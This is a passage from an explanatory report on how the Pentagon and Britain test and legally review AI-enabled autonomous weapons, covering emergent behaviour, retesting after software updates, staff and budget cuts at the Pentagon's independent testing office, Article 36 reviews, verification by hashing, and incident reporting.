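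Testers have to test the whole system as well as its parts, because the parts can interact to produce behaviour that nobody programmed, known as emergent behaviour. Suppose every drone in a swarm has a working geofence and a rule to keep 50 metres from its neighbours. If the swarm bunches up near the boundary, the spacing rule could push the outermost drones across it, even though each rule works when tested alone.

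| Subject | Directive | Developmental guidebook | Operational manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive enemies | Weapons must work against realistic countermeasures | Red teams should attack the weapon before and after it enters service | Tests must include attempts to corrupt or deceive the AI |
| Emergent behaviour | Testers must analyse it | Monitoring in service should look for it | Testers must describe and record it |
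| Software changes | Testers must check that critical safety features still work | Testing should continue throughout the weapon's life | Managers must set criteria that trigger new tests |

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The Pentagon intends to extend it when test procedures for these mature. For now, the manual covers the image classifiers that pose most of the problems with target profiles, but not a drone that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error in a simulator, or a language model that assigns targets to munitions. The directive still requires rigorous tests of such weapons, but there is no comparable method for carrying them out.

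### Testing after the weapon enters service

The guidebook acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare. It therefore recommends continuous monitoring of weapons in service, regular trials in difficult conditions, and red teams that keep attacking them. This approach is realistic, but some faults will still first appear in use, possibly near civilians.

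The manual calls for ways to detect when conditions have drifted from the training data. It also calls for support for automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps after a bad update, but not if the problem is the enemy's new camouflage.

The directive's rules on retesting rely partly on a list of the weapon's operating states. A munition might have states for transit, search, attack and abort, and a table called a state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. Suppose the munition must abort if it loses its link, and an update lets it go back to searching instead. This changes the table, so the testing office may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. The rule is well suited to detecting updates that make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous.

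It is much less suited to retrained classifiers, because a munition could start attacking buses after retraining and still move between the same states as before. Testers must still confirm that the change hasn't degraded critical safety features, but the directive calls only for "appropriate" testing, which could mean tens of thousands of new pictures or an afternoon of simulation.

The manual notes that retraining on the same data may produce a different classifier, because training involves chance. Testers therefore need to record exactly which version they tested.

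### What independent reviews found

In 2023 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a study of how the Air Force tested AI. It found that the service was still at an early stage with modern AI and lacked a standard, repeatable process for testing it. The study recommended putting a senior official in charge of testing AI and doing more research on attacks against it. These findings are now mostly of historical interest, because the Pentagon has since published the manual, the guidebook on autonomy and a companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

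The Pentagon's general testing policies can undermine good guidance. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared those policies with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in quick, repeated rounds. The policies for software and urgent purchases matched these practices most closely, while those for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely left them out. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

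CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules because the risk to human life differs when no crew is on board. Testers could then fly a drone at its geofence repeatedly, as a good trial requires, without risking a pilot. People on the ground would still need protection from a drone that failed the test.

### The testing office after the cuts

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. For autonomous weapons, the office oversees standards for realistic tests, including tests of later changes to the weapons. It also approves the test plans of the largest programmes and of others on its oversight list, and judges whether those weapons have met the standards.

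On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. It had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 had someone in them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left 30. It also allowed for 15 military staff, as Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows how the civilian posts changed:

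| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89, not 126, perhaps because it leaves out directorates that the office later abolished. Most of the restored posts went to space and cyber. The air and land areas, which presumably handle many of the drones and loitering munitions, had 33 posts before the order and 11 in January 2026.

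The number of programmes on the oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 in the four years before that. GAO found that some programmes were removed because their tests had finished or because they had been cancelled or merged. But the office also decided that some programmes no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there are now almost four programmes for each authorised civilian post, compared with about two before the staff cut.

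This comparison leaves out the contractors, whose support Hegseth ended within seven days. The nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and the office's staff lost access to it for about two months. The office also lost nearly all its most senior civilian posts. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office's deputy directors used to rank roughly with two-star generals, which helped when they had to tell a military service that its weapon didn't work.

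Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that there was a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare. This shortage is especially serious for autonomous weapons, because jamming can disable a geofence and a supervisor's link at the same time. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls but, as Military Times points out, did not confirm a case in which this had happened.

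### The 2027 budget and Congress

The administration then proposed to cut the testing account by two-thirds. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), lists $336.1 million for fiscal 2026 and a request for $112.4 million for fiscal 2027. Actual spending in fiscal 2025 was $348.7 million.

Congress has mostly resisted the cuts. In January 2026 negotiators from both chambers agreed on the $336 million, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, the news site ArcaMax reported. Their statement praised the office for helping to prevent "catastrophic failure" of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026). The fiscal 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its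 legal duties. A two-thirds cut would probably not satisfy that requirement unless much of the money was going to something else.

Congress has had more success protecting the office's funding than its staff. Lawmakers asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not submitted it by May. In August the members of the armed services committees urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and sent 26 questions, including whether the arms industry had helped choose which programmes to drop from the oversight list. According to the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor, the House draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill includes a section on the office's deputy directors.

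### Whether slow testing costs lives

Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. His 2025 order called some of the office's work redundant and said it slowed the deployment of the best weapons. He expected the order to save $300 million a year. In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that fewer soldiers have to fight without good weapons.

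In a war, delaying a weapon to test it can lose more lives than the test saves. Suppose a new interceptor would save five soldiers a month. If it works, 15 soldiers it would have saved die during a three-month test. The delay is worthwhile only if the test prevents more than 15 deaths on average, for example through a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people. In peacetime the delay causes few deaths or none, so the same test is much easier to justify.

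Critics reply that fast purchasing lets weapons escape scrutiny altogether. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route skips some of the usual steps to field equipment faster. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Former defence officials objected more broadly in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. They accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but feared losing critical independent oversight.

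The directive's testing rules still apply to a weapon that the office doesn't oversee, but the service that wants the weapon then has more control over how hard the tests are. Cheap weapons are especially likely to fall outside the office's oversight, because cost largely determines which programmes count as major. But cost is a poor guide to danger. A cheap drone that mistakes buses for launchers can kill as many passengers as an expensive missile with the same warhead, and an army will buy many more of the drones.

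The critics seem to have the better argument about the office itself. The Pentagon's own guidebook recommends testing weapons both before and after they enter service, and says that the continued testing takes a lasting commitment of people, infrastructure and data analysis. An army can shorten the tests before fielding or cut the staff who evaluate weapons, but doing both removes the safeguard that makes early fielding acceptable. A better compromise would be to send a new weapon first to places with few civilians or friendly forces, and to widen its use as evidence accumulates.

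### British rules and legal reviews

Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, also called JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers every kind of military AI, from office software to weapons, which makes it harder to avoid than the American manual by choosing a different kind of AI. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in the main parts of the ministry, and requires teams to manage risks throughout a system's life. It is mostly about who must manage a risk and what they have to consider, and gives testers less detail than the American manual on how to hold back data and attack the software.

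Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews. The directive requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

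To judge an autonomous weapon, lawyers need to know whether soldiers can direct it at lawful targets, which depends on how well its limits work. They can judge some other weapons from a description alone. A bullet designed to explode inside a person, for example, is illegal whatever the test results. Suppose tests show that an autonomous munition wrongly flags one in 1,000 civilian vehicles as a target. If it examines 20 such vehicles on a remote ridge, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is about 2%. If it examines 1,000 near a town, the chance is about 63%. A lawyer might approve the munition for the ridge and forbid its use near the town, but would have no basis for that distinction without the test data.

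The same lawyer would need to know how far the munition strays under jamming and what it does after losing its link, which a single accuracy figure from the manufacturer doesn't show. Updates also make an old legal opinion unreliable, because it covered a version the army may no longer use.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers usually estimate that about 20 at most are known to review weapons systematically. Others may do so secretly. Some states import most of their weapons and may rely on the seller's test results, but the seller has a commercial reason to share only the good ones. The protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

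### Why outsiders cannot check

Armies have good reasons to keep test results secret. An enemy who learned that a seeker fails against a certain paint pattern could use that pattern. But secrecy also hides poor tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a weapon did well or was never properly tested.

The testing office's public annual reports used to give outsiders some of this information about major American weapons. According to the lawmakers' August letter, the Pentagon had removed all of them from the office's website by July 31, 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the removal at the end of August. The lawmakers point out that the reports were already unclassified, and that the law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any report that is classified or restricted. Protecting secrets therefore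 doesn't explain the removal.

The Pentagon doesn't say which autonomous weapons have been through its senior review. It could publish how many it approved, rejected or exempted by waiver each year without revealing how they work. It could also disclose how much time red teams had and whether testers used data that the developers hadn't seen. An enemy would learn little from this, but Congress and allies could tell whether the reviews were serious.

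Software is a harder problem, because an army can change it after an inspection. Inspectors could compute a cryptographic hash of the software, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the software, and compute it again later to check for changes. But they would need access to the weapon each time, and if an army updates its drones every week, the hash would often change for legitimate reasons. Inspectors also can't tell from a matching hash what the software does.

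In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking the engagements instead. Armies would keep a secure record of how people controlled each attack, and use hashes to prove later that nobody had altered it. Inspectors would need to see a full record only if someone questioned an attack, which would protect most military secrets. But an army could still record false information, and a drone that works without a communications link may destroy its own record when it explodes.

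### Incident records and shared tests

The Senate's draft defence bill would create a shared record of failures and near misses, which could reveal faults that individual units overlook. Earlier accidents suggest that it could help, since there were warning signs before both the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the gun accident at Lohatla.

Civil aviation offers a model in the confidential system NASA has run since 1976, through which American pilots and controllers report near misses and mistakes. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A military version would need similar protection, since an operator who expects punishment will not report that a drone nearly attacked an ambulance. The protection shouldn't cover people who deliberately break the law of war.

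To help testers, each entry in the record would need the software version, the settings, the limit that failed and the conditions at the time. The record would also need to show how much armies had used the weapon, because ten boundary violations are alarming in 100 flights but may not be in a million. Near misses are worth recording too, since a munition that crosses its geofence over an empty field has the same fault as one that crosses it over a village.

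Common test standards could let countries share the work of testing. More than 50 states have endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI, which calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life but sets no pass mark. Allies that buy the same drone could go further and agree on the same trials against jamming and decoys, so that none would have to repeat them all. They could also pool pictures of vehicles from their own countries to test whether a classifier trained on one country's buses recognises another's. They would have to keep the shared pictures from the manufacturer, whose developers could otherwise tune the next version to pass.
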